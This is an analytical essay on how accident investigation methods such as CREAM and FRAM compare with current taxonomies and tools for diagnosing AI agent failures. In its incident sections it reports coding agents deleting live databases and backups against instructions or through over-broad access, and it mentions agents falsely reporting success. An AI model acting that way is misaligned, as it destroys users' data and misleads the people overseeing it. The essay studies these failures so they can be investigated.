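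Hollnagel and Macleod (*Loss Prevention Bulletin*, 2019) use the Chernobyl nuclear accident as an example. An international advisory group reported in 1986 that the operators' errors and rule violations, combined with features of the reactor, had caused the accident. In 1992 the same group gave much more weight to the reactor's physical characteristics, the design of its control rods and how the control room presented safety information. Different assumptions may not explain the whole change, because the group may also have learned new facts in those six years.

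CREAM is open to this objection. DREAM has no category for a garden owner who won't cut his hedge, so a DREAM chart can't show that cause even when the hedge contributed to a collision. The usual defence is Ljung Aust and colleagues' rule that analysts need evidence from the case for every category they choose. That guards against listing causes that weren't present in the accident, but it doesn't help analysts record causes the method has no category for.

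A better defence is that an investigator without a list has assumptions too. Hollnagel and Speziali say that nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind. Somebody who distrusts CREAM can at least read its tables and notice that the garden owner is missing, which is harder when the assumptions exist only in an investigator's head. Analysts can also extend the tables, as Baxter did when he found that his pilots had been admiring the view, but this works only if they record the facts that fit no category.

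The list of categories is also only one limit on what investigators find. Hollnagel and Macleod mention deadlines, budgets, political pressure and the search for somebody to punish. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, point out that the factors accident models highlight in other people's work also affect investigators, although few people apply the models to investigations. An overworked team with an unclear brief will miss things for much the same reasons as an overworked crew, and a longer list won't help much.

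### Hindsight

*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) describes several ways that knowing the outcome distorts an explanation. One is that investigators group scattered evidence under a single heading. After an airliner hit a mountainside near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators concluded that the crew had been in a hurry. They cited a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a different runway, and earlier remarks about making up for a late departure. Dekker objects that these fragments came from more than half an hour of flight and that each had its own context. Once investigators have "hurry" in mind, they also tend to look for more signs of it.

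An analyst using CREAM could make the same mistake by listing "excessive demand" as a cause of every error on the flight. The rule that each category needs evidence helps prevent this if the analyst applies it strictly to each causal link. A remark about keeping the speed up would then be evidence of haste at that moment, but the analyst would need other evidence that haste affected an error half an hour later.

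Hindsight also makes people judge an action against information or rules that seem important only afterwards. After the Cali crash, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning the wrong way. Dekker replies that information can be physically available without the crew being able to notice it, given everything else they were doing. The category "observation missed" has the same problem, because to use it an analyst has to decide that the crew should have observed something.

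The same applies to broken rules. On Piper Alpha, an oil platform destroyed by fire and explosion in 1988, staff who had finished a maintenance job were supposed to hand back their work permits in person. Hollnagel and Macleod report that this meeting clashed with the operators' shift handover, so the staff got into the habit of leaving the permits on a desk. The label "procedure violation" would be accurate, but an analysis that stopped there would miss the clash that led to the habit. Dekker notes that practice differs from written procedure even in uneventful work, so finding a difference after an accident explains very little.

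A linked scheme gives some protection here because the analyst has to ask why the crew missed the instrument or why the staff broke the rule, at least until the evidence runs out.

Dekker also criticises counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. He argues that saying what people could have done to avoid an accident doesn't explain why they did what they did. This is true of a statement like "driver A could have slowed down", but any claim about causes relies on some counterfactual. An analyst who records the hedge as a cause is claiming that A would probably have seen the other car without it. Dekker accepts that counterfactuals can help find countermeasures, so he mainly objects to using them in place of an explanation of someone's behaviour.

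### Whether analysts invent the causes

Dekker goes further and calls the "hurry" in the Cali report an artefact of the investigator. Hollnagel and Macleod similarly argue that determining a cause is a psychological process that can never be entirely free of bias. They define a cause as a limited set of aspects of a situation that someone identifies afterwards as necessary and sufficient for the outcome. People want a cause because accidents are frightening and a familiar explanation is a relief.

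Analysts choose which action to classify, which contributing factors to record and how far back to go, and a car maker and a road authority could reasonably choose differently. The factors they choose can still be real. The hedge, for example, was two metres high and blocked the view whether or not anybody later put it in a chart. The objection that analysts invent causes is much stronger for A's supposed expectation that other drivers would give way, since the analyst only inferred it.

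In discussing the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, Hollnagel and Macleod don't treat all explanations as equal. The company that part-owned the plant blamed a disgruntled employee who had added water to a tank. Hollnagel and Macleod consider sabotage the least likely of four possible initiating events. They think it more probable that the leak began when staff used nitrogen pressure to move hazardous liquids after the pump seals had failed. They are surely right to suspect the company's motives, but their dispute with it makes sense only if one of these things happened and the other didn't. They also argue that the emergency systems should never have been out of service, whichever event started the leak. Conclusions like this are safer than one about the initiating event because they hold under several accounts of the accident.

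The objection is a strong argument against the idea of a single root cause. Hollnagel and Speziali point out that removing one cause doesn't guarantee safety, since the same outcome can come about in other ways. A CREAM chart with several branches doesn't imply that removing any one cause would guarantee safety.

### Accidents without a failure

A more radical criticism is that some accidents happen without any failure for analysts to trace. Hollnagel and Macleod argue that people constantly adjust their work to the time and resources they have. These adjustments are approximate and nearly always work, but occasionally several combine unexpectedly and cause an accident.

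They retell a case in which a supervisor issued a permit for hot work on a new pipeline in a trench. Later, while he was busy some distance away, he was asked for a second permit, to remove a plate and finish emptying a connecting line. He judged that the two jobs were far enough apart and didn't go back to look. But rain had left pools of water in the trench. A few litres of liquid hydrocarbon ran out, spread across the water and caught fire from the hot work 20 metres away, killing the man who was opening the pipe.

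An analyst using CREAM could record that the supervisor issued the second permit too early because he was busy elsewhere and so hadn't seen the pools. Each step is plausible, and the chart might lead the company to reduce its supervisors' workload. But it treats a decision that busy supervisors often have to make as an error, and it leaves out the combination of rain, leftover liquid and hot work that made the decision fatal this time.

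Hollnagel designed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) for such cases. The analyst first describes the functions that make up the work when it goes well, such as issuing permits, welding and emptying the line. Each function has six aspects: its input, output, timing, control, preconditions and resources. The analyst then considers how each function can vary and how its output can affect other functions. According to the FRAM guide to analysing past events, *Retrospective Analysis*, the analyst next works out how much the functions actually varied in this case and how they affected one another. The last step is to propose ways to monitor and dampen the variation. In the trench, safe welding requires that no fuel is nearby, and the rain connected that precondition to the liquid from the other job. A sensible proposal would be to inspect the trench again after rain.

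The guide says that the result explains what happened but doesn't necessarily identify specific causes. The FRAM account of the trench is still causal, since the water carried the fuel to the flame. It adds the combination, which a CREAM chart can't express, so the CREAM chart is incomplete but not false. Hindsight bias affects FRAM too, because an analyst who knows about the fire will find it easier to think of the rain.

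### Hollnagel's change of mind

Hollnagel came to this position gradually. Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, already recommended avoiding the term "human error" and studying how performance varies and how people control it. Hollnagel presented FRAM in a book in 2004. In the 2008 survey, he and Speziali still considered CREAM suitable for some accidents, and they insisted that FRAM wasn't simply better than root cause analysis, since each suited different problems.

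By 2012 Hollnagel was calling CREAM obsolete without that qualification. In the same note, he describes FRAM as what CREAM might have been if he had known more at the time. He now regards the words "cognitive reliability" in the name as a misleading simplification, because they imply that performance is the output of mental processes that either work or fail. He also says that CREAM doesn't really support the concept of error, though nobody seems to have noticed.

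The rejection of CREAM by its own inventor deserves to be taken seriously, but his reasons are theoretical. He doesn't claim that analysts using CREAM failed to agree, or that anyone checked its findings and found them wrong.

### Categories and links in other methods

Other well-known methods differ in how much of the analysis they fix in advance. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts human failures into levels. AcciMap is a diagram of the factors that contributed to an accident, from government down to the physical events. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem, and CAST is the procedure for applying STAMP to accidents.

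| Method | Fixed cause categories? | Fixed links between them? | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Yes | Yes | Follows the tables back from an error mode |
| HFACS | Yes, on four levels | No | Chooses the categories that apply on each level |
| AcciMap | No, only the levels | No | Describes factors freely and draws arrows between them |
| STAMP/CAST | No | No | Looks for safety constraints that nobody enforced, and asks why |
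| FRAM | No | No, only six aspects through which functions can connect | Describes how ordinary variations combined |

HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The order suggests that higher levels affect lower ones, but HFACS has no table linking poor supervision to fatigue, or fatigue to a particular act. In STAMP, analysts take the connections from the system under study, such as the instructions a manager gives and the reports the manager receives.

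Fixed categories make it easier to count causes across many accidents and to calculate a kappa. With AcciMap or FRAM, someone first has to decide whether one analyst's "rushed handover" means the same thing as another's "meeting skipped at shift change". But analysts using these methods can describe the garden owner or the rain without first having a table of categories revised. Hollnagel and Speziali write that FRAM users need to know the field well because the method gives them no list of causes, and that STAMP, as it stood in 2008, was suitable only for experienced users.

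### Matching the method to the accident

The Swedish regulator had commissioned the survey because the country's nuclear industry had used the same investigation method since the 1990s. Hollnagel and Speziali began with 21 methods and classified nine of them by the coupling and tractability of the systems they suit. Coupling is how closely the parts of a system depend on one another, and so how fast trouble spreads. Tractability is how easy the system is to describe. Unlike a hospital emergency department, a post office is tractable, because people know how it works and it doesn't change while they describe it.

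| | Tractable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | CREAM, the Swiss cheese model, MTO (the method the industry was using) | STAMP, FRAM |
| Loosely coupled | Root cause analysis and three others | None |

Hollnagel and Speziali call CREAM a borderline case that analysts could in principle also apply to intractable systems. In the foreword to their survey, the regulator writes that a nuclear plant as a whole is tightly coupled and intractable, so it needs methods like STAMP and FRAM, but that most of the incidents the industry investigates belong to a "less tightly coupled and more tractable" group that suits CREAM and MTO. The regulator was probably comparing single incidents with the whole plant, in which case the two descriptions are compatible. The regulator also applies the survey's results to incidents, whereas Hollnagel and Speziali considered only accidents, though they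 thought the same approach would likely work for both.

Hollnagel and Speziali argued for their classification by comparing the assumptions behind the nine methods. They didn't run all nine on the same accident to see which explained it best, and two of the nine were Hollnagel's own.

They do offer six questions for investigators to ask before choosing a method. Three concern tractability: whether something similar had happened before, whether the organisation had procedures for responding, and whether people quickly brought the situation under control. The other three concern coupling: whether the accident stayed within one part of the system, whether its consequences were familiar, and whether they were in proportion to what started it.

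The collision at the T-junction involved two cars, resembled earlier incidents there and was over in seconds, so a simpler method than CREAM might be enough. In the trench fire, a few litres of liquid from one job killed a man because of another job 20 metres away, which suggests tight coupling. According to Hollnagel and Speziali's table, CREAM would still suit the fire if the work was easy enough to describe. An investigator who took the regulator's wording literally would choose a different method.

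## How AI agent failures are labelled today

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a firm's live database, although the firm's founder had told it to change nothing. Investigators could record this failure very differently, depending on the structure of their scheme:

| Structure | What the investigator records |
|---|---|
| Flat list | "Insufficient control" |
| Hierarchy | "Insufficient control", which is a failure "during interaction" |
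| Separate lists of symptoms and causes | Symptom: the data are gone. Cause: the agent could run destructive commands on the live system |

*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into those inside one agent (in reasoning, planning, action, memory or environment) and those between agents (such as failures of communication, trust or termination). A hierarchy like this sorts failures by kind but doesn't link them to their causes, so it is no better than a flat list for tracing why a failure happened. An engineer who learns that an agent's memory failed knows where to look, but not why it failed.

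### Public collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository) collect publicly reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. Each entry summarises a case and links to news reports about it. AIAAIC also has a field for the system's name, and the AI Incident Database names the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds cases by automatically processing news articles. All three therefore depend mostly on what journalists could find out.

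*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists five facts as missing from both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database: how autonomously the agent was working, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether it had to stop for approval, whether anybody could undo the result, and who bore the harm. The AI Incident Database does in fact name harmed parties, but the other gaps make it hard to look for causes. For example, if an agent deleted 200 emails after a single instruction, an investigator would ask why nothing made it stop for approval. If the owner had approved every deletion, the investigator would instead ask what the owner could see on the screen.

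Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched the 3,754 records that the two collections held in June 2026. They looked for 98 agent products by name, entries tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates. After checking each one against its sources, they kept 695 incidents. They excluded 135 records that didn't involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure didn't arise between an agent and people.

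Two of the researchers then described what had gone wrong in 200 of these incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds, which produced twelve failure modes. They also coded autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent acted on its own between exchanges with the user.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
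|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 |
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
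| When wrong | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |

The search probably missed about a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two collections. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it hadn't picked up, and 23 qualified. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,775 would qualify, in addition to the 695 incidents already included. All 23 fitted the existing modes, which supports the categories, but the counts are probably too low.

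The counts also cover only failures reported in the press, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so comparing them with the others partly means comparing newer systems with older ones. "High autonomy" covers both users who approve the agent's plan beforehand and users who see only a summary afterwards, though only the first group has a chance to object before the agent acts.

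An incident can have several failure modes. The counts in the table add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident, but the scheme doesn't record how the modes in one incident are related. In one case, a Cursor coding agent doing a routine task for the firm PocketOS deleted the firm's database and backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that had been issued for managing web domains but also gave it control over the live system. An analyst could reasonably record overextension of delegated authority, no timely intervention and no effective repair. Those three labels wouldn't show that the token made the deletion possible, that the speed kept anyone from stopping it, or that the loss of the backups made it hard to repair.

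### Labels on agent traces

An agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, contains far more detail than a news report. Many researchers who label traces start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 failure modes for systems in which several agents work together:

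| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, step repetition, loss of conversation history, unawareness of termination conditions |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset, failure to ask for clarification, task derailment, information withholding, ignoring another agent's input, mismatch between reasoning and action |
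| Task verification | Premature termination, no or incomplete verification, incorrect verification |

Human experts who labelled the same traces reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88, and 0.79 on systems that weren't used to develop the taxonomy. An LLM that labelled traces reached a kappa of 0.77 with the experts. These values are high, but they measure agreement on which failures occurred in a run, not on how one failure led to another.

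In one example from Cemri and colleagues, an agent that handles phone functions doesn't tell the supervising agent what kind of username a login requires. The supervisor doesn't ask, and its login attempts keep failing. An analyst can label this as both information withholding and failure to ask for clarification. But the labels don't show that either agent could have prevented the failed logins by sharing or requesting this information, which an engineer would need to know before deciding which agent to change.

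MAST fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for agents that each keep their own private information, and compares it with MAST mode by mode. The MAST modes of step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset have no counterpart in the new taxonomy, because they presuppose a shared process. MAST also lacks some of the new modes, such as undiscovered capability. A researcher who compared MAST counts between systems with and without a shared process could mistake a difference in which failures are possible for a difference in how well the agents work.

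Researchers may also use the same code for different things. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint, which didn't fit any single MAST mode cleanly. The paper assigns the case to mode 2.4 as the closest match, and describes that mode as agents arriving at different interpretations of the same target. In MAST, mode 2.4 is information withholding, so anyone who pooled these results with other people's by code number would miscount the case as information withholding.

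Sometimes the right category is missing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a text search of 58 failed runs from a public collection. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had shut down the agent that directed the others. The scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. MAST has no mode for this. The collection labels each failure with a responsible agent, and in most of these runs that was not the agent the filter had shut down.

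### A label that mixes symptom and cause

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, drew partly on MAST for a newer taxonomy that labels individual steps. They decided against using MAST's data to test it because the data contain failure types for whole runs, without the steps or the reasons. Their taxonomy has ten labels:

| Dimension | Labels |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong context, instruction unfollowing, insufficient context, context miss |
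| Control flow | Termination miss, premature termination, step loop |
| Action | Action mismatch, invocation issue, execution failure |

Their program, AgentScope, turns a trace into a graph whose edges show which steps depended on which. It then checks each label against a written condition. For "action mismatch", an LLM judges whether a tool call fits the purpose of the reasoning step just before it. The scheme has no table linking the labels to each other, so it gives no way to tell whether a context miss is a plausible reason for a step loop.

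The three dimensions are supposed to show where in a trace a failure appears, but "insufficient context" also includes the cause. Bi and colleagues define it as missing information in the model's input that causes errors in reasoning and decisions. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day because nobody told it the travel date, the label covers both the symptom (the wrong booking) and the cause (the missing date). If an analyst then finds that the date was in the input and the agent overlooked it, the analyst has to change the label to "context miss", although the agent did the same thing. In CREAM, the error mode would still be "wrong object" and only the cause would change.

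Hollnagel found the same problem in older lists of human errors, but it is easier to fix for AI agents because an analyst can often check in the trace whether the date was there. Some researchers have added rules that help. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) requires its labellers to anchor every label to the first point where the run went wrong, and to treat the final error as only a symptom. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses an LLM to analyse failed tasks, and requires it to separate confirmed errors from inferred causes and cite a specific file and field for each claim. People who already use MAST could adopt both rules without a new taxonomy.

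### Separate lists for faults, symptoms and causes

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, came closer to CREAM's separation of error modes from causes. They collected 13,602 bug reports and repairs from 40 open-source agent projects and studied a sample of 385 faults in detail. They classified each fault three times, once from each of these lists:

| List | Size | Most common entries |
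|---|---|---|
| Fault type: what was wrong in the software | 34 types | Structured data errors are among the larger types |
| Symptom: what the developer noticed | 12 categories | Data and validation errors (80), runtime execution errors (68), unhandled exceptions (45) |
| Root cause: why the fault arose | 12 categories | Data schema mismatches (101), dependency drift (79), state management complexity (51) |

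A data schema mismatch occurs when one component produces data in a form that the next can't read. Dependency drift occurs when an outside software library changes and the agent's software no longer works with it.

Shah and colleagues classify one fault by its type (a wrong setting for the language model), its symptom (failed interaction with the model) and its root cause (ambiguous configuration). A reader who doubts the root cause can reject it and keep the type and symptom.

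Two of the researchers did the classifying in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle disagreements. This is a good way to improve a scheme, but it doesn't show how well two people would agree without conferring. In a survey of 145 developers, about 84 per cent said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. One respondent objected that many failures involve output that looks correct but is logically wrong, which the categories don't clearly cover.

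The scheme mainly covers faults in scaffolds. Many are problems such as a library that won't install, and only 24 of the 385 faults showed up as odd behaviour by an agent. Shah and colleagues took their cases from closed reports and accepted repairs, so the sample probably includes few bad model decisions that couldn't be fixed in the code.

### Support, confidence and lift

Shah and colleagues next looked for categories that tended to occur together, and expressed the results as association rules of the form "symptom X → root cause Y". They call the symptom the antecedent and the root cause the consequent. CREAM uses these terms the other way round, with the antecedent explaining the consequent.

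Three numbers describe a rule. Support is the share of all cases that have both X and Y. Confidence is the share of the cases with X that also have Y. Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all cases that have Y, so it shows how much more common Y is when X is present:

support = cases with X and Y ÷ all cases

confidence = cases with X and Y ÷ cases with X

lift = confidence ÷ (cases with Y ÷ all cases)

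Suppose an analyst has labelled 100 failed runs:

| Rule | Runs with X | Runs with Y | Runs with both | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report of success → vague instructions | 20 | 60 | 12 | 12% | 60% | 1 |
| Access denied → expired password | 16 | 10 | 8 | 8% | 50% | 5 |

The rule about vague instructions has higher support and confidence, but it is useless because vague instructions are no more common in runs with a false report of success than in all runs, where they appear 60 per cent of the time. By contrast, an expired password is five times as common in runs where access was denied as it is overall.

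Shah and colleagues ranked their rules by confidence and kept those of at least 30 per cent. They don't report lift, but it follows from their totals. These are their five strongest rules from symptom to root cause:

| Symptom → root cause | Faults with both | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation errors → dependency drift | 26 | 6.8% | 93% | 4.5 |
| Build errors → dependency drift | 18 | 4.7% | 56% | 2.7 |
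| Agent behaviour anomalies → state management complexity | 12 | 3.1% | 50% | 3.8 |
| LLM interaction errors → model interface instability | 10 | 2.6% | 45% | 4.2 |
| Unhandled exceptions → error propagation failures | 19 | 4.9% | 42% | 5.6 |

The published root cause counts add up to 361, not 385. If 361 is the right total, each lift is about 6 per cent lower, but their order stays the same.

The rule with the lowest confidence has the highest lift because error propagation failures are rare overall (29 cases). But this rule is partly true by definition, since an unhandled exception is an error that no part of the program dealt with, and an error propagation failure means that the program passed its errors on badly. Two people reading the same bug report would naturally choose both labels. Installation errors and dependency drift overlap in the same way, so the strongest rules may be the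 least surprising.

The rules linking fault types to symptoms are similar. Defects in drawing the user interface appeared as interface errors in 77 per cent of cases, failures to handle exceptions appeared as unhandled exceptions in 67 per cent, and structured data errors appeared as data and validation errors in 61 per cent.

Shah and colleagues found that 77 per cent of drawing defects showed up as interface errors, and they conclude that an interface error usually comes from a drawing defect. The conclusion doesn't follow from that figure, though it happens to be true in their data, where drawing defects caused 10 of the 15 interface errors. The same inference would fail for other rules. Failed calls to the language model showed up as runtime errors in 36 per cent of cases, but they account for only 10 of the 68 runtime errors, or 15 per cent.

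### Why an association is weaker than a causal link

An association rule, like a link in CREAM's tables, can't show what happened in a particular case. When an installation fails, an engineer who knows the 93 per cent rule should suspect a changed library first, but still has to compare the versions to find out whether a library changed.

Two categories can also occur together without either causing the other. Suppose heavy traffic makes an agent's memory unreliable and its tools time out. Memory failures and timeouts will then have a high lift, but repairing the memory won't prevent timeouts.

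The scheme also gives each fault only one root cause. If a schema mismatch corrupts an agent's memory, which then sends the agent into a loop, the analyst has to choose either the mismatch or the corrupted memory as the root cause. A CREAM chart would include both, in order.

Shah and colleagues say that their rules describe co-occurrence, not causation, but they also call the rules "propagation patterns" and draw them as paths. The data contain no times or intermediate steps, so the rules can't show that anything propagated. The only evidence for causes comes from the individual bug reports, where the researchers could see what the developers had fixed.

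Unlike CREAM's links, the rules have numerical values such as lift. Adding a lift value to each link would help investigators decide which causes to check first, but they would still need to check them.

### What flat labels do well

Flat labels are quick to assign, including by machine. AgentScope takes about 25 seconds to label a trace with four steps and 750 seconds for one with 120. By comparison, Baxter thought a second analyst would need weeks just to learn to code his aviation reports with CREAM.

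Failure labels are also easy to count, and sometimes a count is enough. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used MAST to compare ways of letting an agent consult a stronger model. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, agents often ignored the advice when something outside the agent decided when to give it. A developer can act on that finding without a causal chart. *Ask Your Advisor* also cautions that several MAST modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a system whose agents never communicate will always appear to do well on those modes.

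Counts can also help researchers decide where to look for causes. In the study of 695 incidents, 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" (90 per cent) involved high autonomy, 2.6 times the 35 per cent share among all incidents. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common such failures are. People plausibly have less time to step in when an agent works alone.

Agreement on the labels is also good. Two researchers in that study independently coded 139 incidents, and kappa for the twelve modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5 per cent exact agreement on the main MAST label. Nobody has published comparable figures for whole causal chains in agent failures, and the road-accident results suggest agreement would be lower.

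Automatic labelling is less dependable than MAST's kappa of 0.77 suggests. Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 runs in which they had planted failures of known types. AgentScope identified the right type in 42 to 46 per cent of runs, and an ordinary LLM judge did so in 18 to 21 per cent. The test was also lenient, because every planted failure belonged to one of the ten types and AgentScope was counted as correct if any label it suggested was right. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that LLM judges can disagree about the detailed reason for a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

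A good list of labels can still help LLMs locate the source of a failure. *Agent System Operations* (2026) reports that giving them a detailed failure taxonomy called AgentFail improved their accuracy at this task by about 15 per cent. So flat labels may be useful for a first pass, after which an analyst can trace the causes of the few failures that matter most.

### What reporting rules ask for

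Some regulators already want companies to explain what caused a failure as well as label it. The final EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Providers that sign it and whose models pose systemic risks commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Their reports should include the chain of events that led to the incident and a root cause analysis. The analysis should describe the model outputs that led to the incident, directly or indirectly, and what contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

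Other rules require less. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, requires providers to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must then investigate, but the link itself only connects the system to the harm, as "operator error" connects a person to an accident. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to include a root cause analysis.

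The Code of Practice comes closest to CREAM's purpose, but it doesn't prescribe a method, a list of causes or a stop rule. The contributing factors it names are all close to the model. A company that reported the PocketOS deletion could describe the prompt, the command and the missing safeguard, and stop there. It would have no particular reason to ask who had issued such a powerful token for managing web domains, or why nobody had noticed.

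## Finding the cause in an agent's record

An AI agent leaves much more evidence for the links in a causal chart than a driver does. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills pays the same invoice twice. An investigator can look in four places:

| Evidence | What the investigator might learn |
|---|---|
| Trace | The agent called the payment tool, got a message that the request had timed out, and called it again |
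| Configuration | Nobody had switched on the tool's check for duplicate payments |
| Stated reasoning | The agent wrote that the first payment had probably failed |
| Reruns | The agent pays twice less often when the message is clearer |

The trace is enough to establish the error mode, since it shows the agent repeating a step. The other three help identify the causes, but only the reruns test a causal link directly. Investigators couldn't test driver A's accident this way, because they couldn't repeat his approach to the T-junction with the hedge trimmed.

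Most research so far has used only the trace, and has asked a narrower question than CREAM does.

### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means naming the component responsible for a failure and the step that decided the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and marking the agent and step at fault. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

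The experts looked for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. They didn't rerun anything, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened.

The definition is also ambiguous. It keeps the steps before the mistake unchanged and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". If that means correcting every later mistake, the first mistake in a run always counts as decisive, however trivial. If it means changing only what resulted from the mistake, a run with two independent fatal errors has no decisive error, because correcting either one leaves the other.

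In 2025, an LLM that read the whole log at once named the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5 per cent of cases. Showing the LLM one step at a time worked best for finding the step that caused the failure, but it was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 12 per cent.

LLMs have since become much better at finding the faulty step in short logs. Who&When includes 126 failures from automatically generated systems, with logs of at most ten steps. Given the whole log and the correct answer to the question, GPT-4o found the faulty step in 12.5 per cent of these failures. With essentially the same prompt in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 51.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.3 per cent, according to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. The other 58 failures come from a hand-built system whose logs run to as many as 130 steps. On these, AgentScope,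 the program by Bi and colleagues, located between 22 and 34 per cent of the errors.

### Searching for the first divergence

In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI argued in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that LLM judges do poorly on long records because they settle on a plausible cause before reading most of the evidence. To test this, they collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, over a hundred times the median in Who&When. Each record includes the trace, settings, system logs and test results, and people labelled the first consequential error in each run.

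The judge must label the first error rather than its final symptom, so it looks for the first point where the run diverged from what an ideal agent would have done. When a broken environment or a faulty test started the failure, the judge must still name that as the cause, even if the agent then handled the problem clumsily.

The procedure, called Continual Search, has four turns. For this dataset they are:

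1. The judge searches the record and gives an answer.
2. It treats that answer as untested, rereads the run from the start, derives an answer again and keeps the better supported one.
3. It gets a list of the files it hasn't opened, and opens them all. From now on it may change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only with an exact quotation as evidence.
4. It opens anything still unread and gives its final answer.

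In one case, opening more files changed the judge's verdict. A user had asked an agent to schedule an event, email a friend about it and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. The agent sent the email, waited once for a reply and finished. After two turns, the judge blamed the agent for giving up too soon, because its 180-second wait had returned in about three seconds. In the third turn, the judge opened the configuration and the console log and found that the full 180 seconds had passed in simulated time. The environment had never delivered anything, so the judge blamed the environment instead.

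For comparison, the researchers gave the same judges the same first turn, and then only asked them to reconsider and reverify their answer. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Benchmark | Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (the 50 long runs) | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
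| TRAIL (148 runs) | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| TELBench (33 runs) | Opus 4.8 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| Who&When (126 runs) | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

On TRAIL, Continual Search also beat a majority vote over four separate answers from Opus 4.8 (0.430) and a panel of four different models (0.431), so continuing one search evidently works better than combining four that each stop early.

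The gains are weaker evidence that judges can find the first divergence. The scores for MegaRCA-Mix and TRAIL measure only whether the judge named the right category of failure. On TELBench, which scores the location of the first harmful error, Opus 4.8 went from three correct answers out of 33 to five, and GPT-5.5 went from six to eight. Opus 4.8 did not improve on the longest third of the records in MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench, where more searching should help most.

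On the short Who&When logs, the extra turns made the results worse. The judge had already read the whole log, so the prompts only pushed it to change its answer. The rule for the third and fourth turns also prevents a judge that has picked too early a cause from switching to a later one.

### One root cause or a chart

Neither CREAM nor the first-divergence rule treats the final error as much of an explanation. But CREAM starts from a wrong action and searches backwards for its causes, whereas the Scale AI judge looks for the first thing that went wrong and stops there. In the case of the unanswered email, the judge attributes the failure to the environment but doesn't examine why the environment didn't reply. An analyst using CREAM would start from that first divergence and look for its causes.

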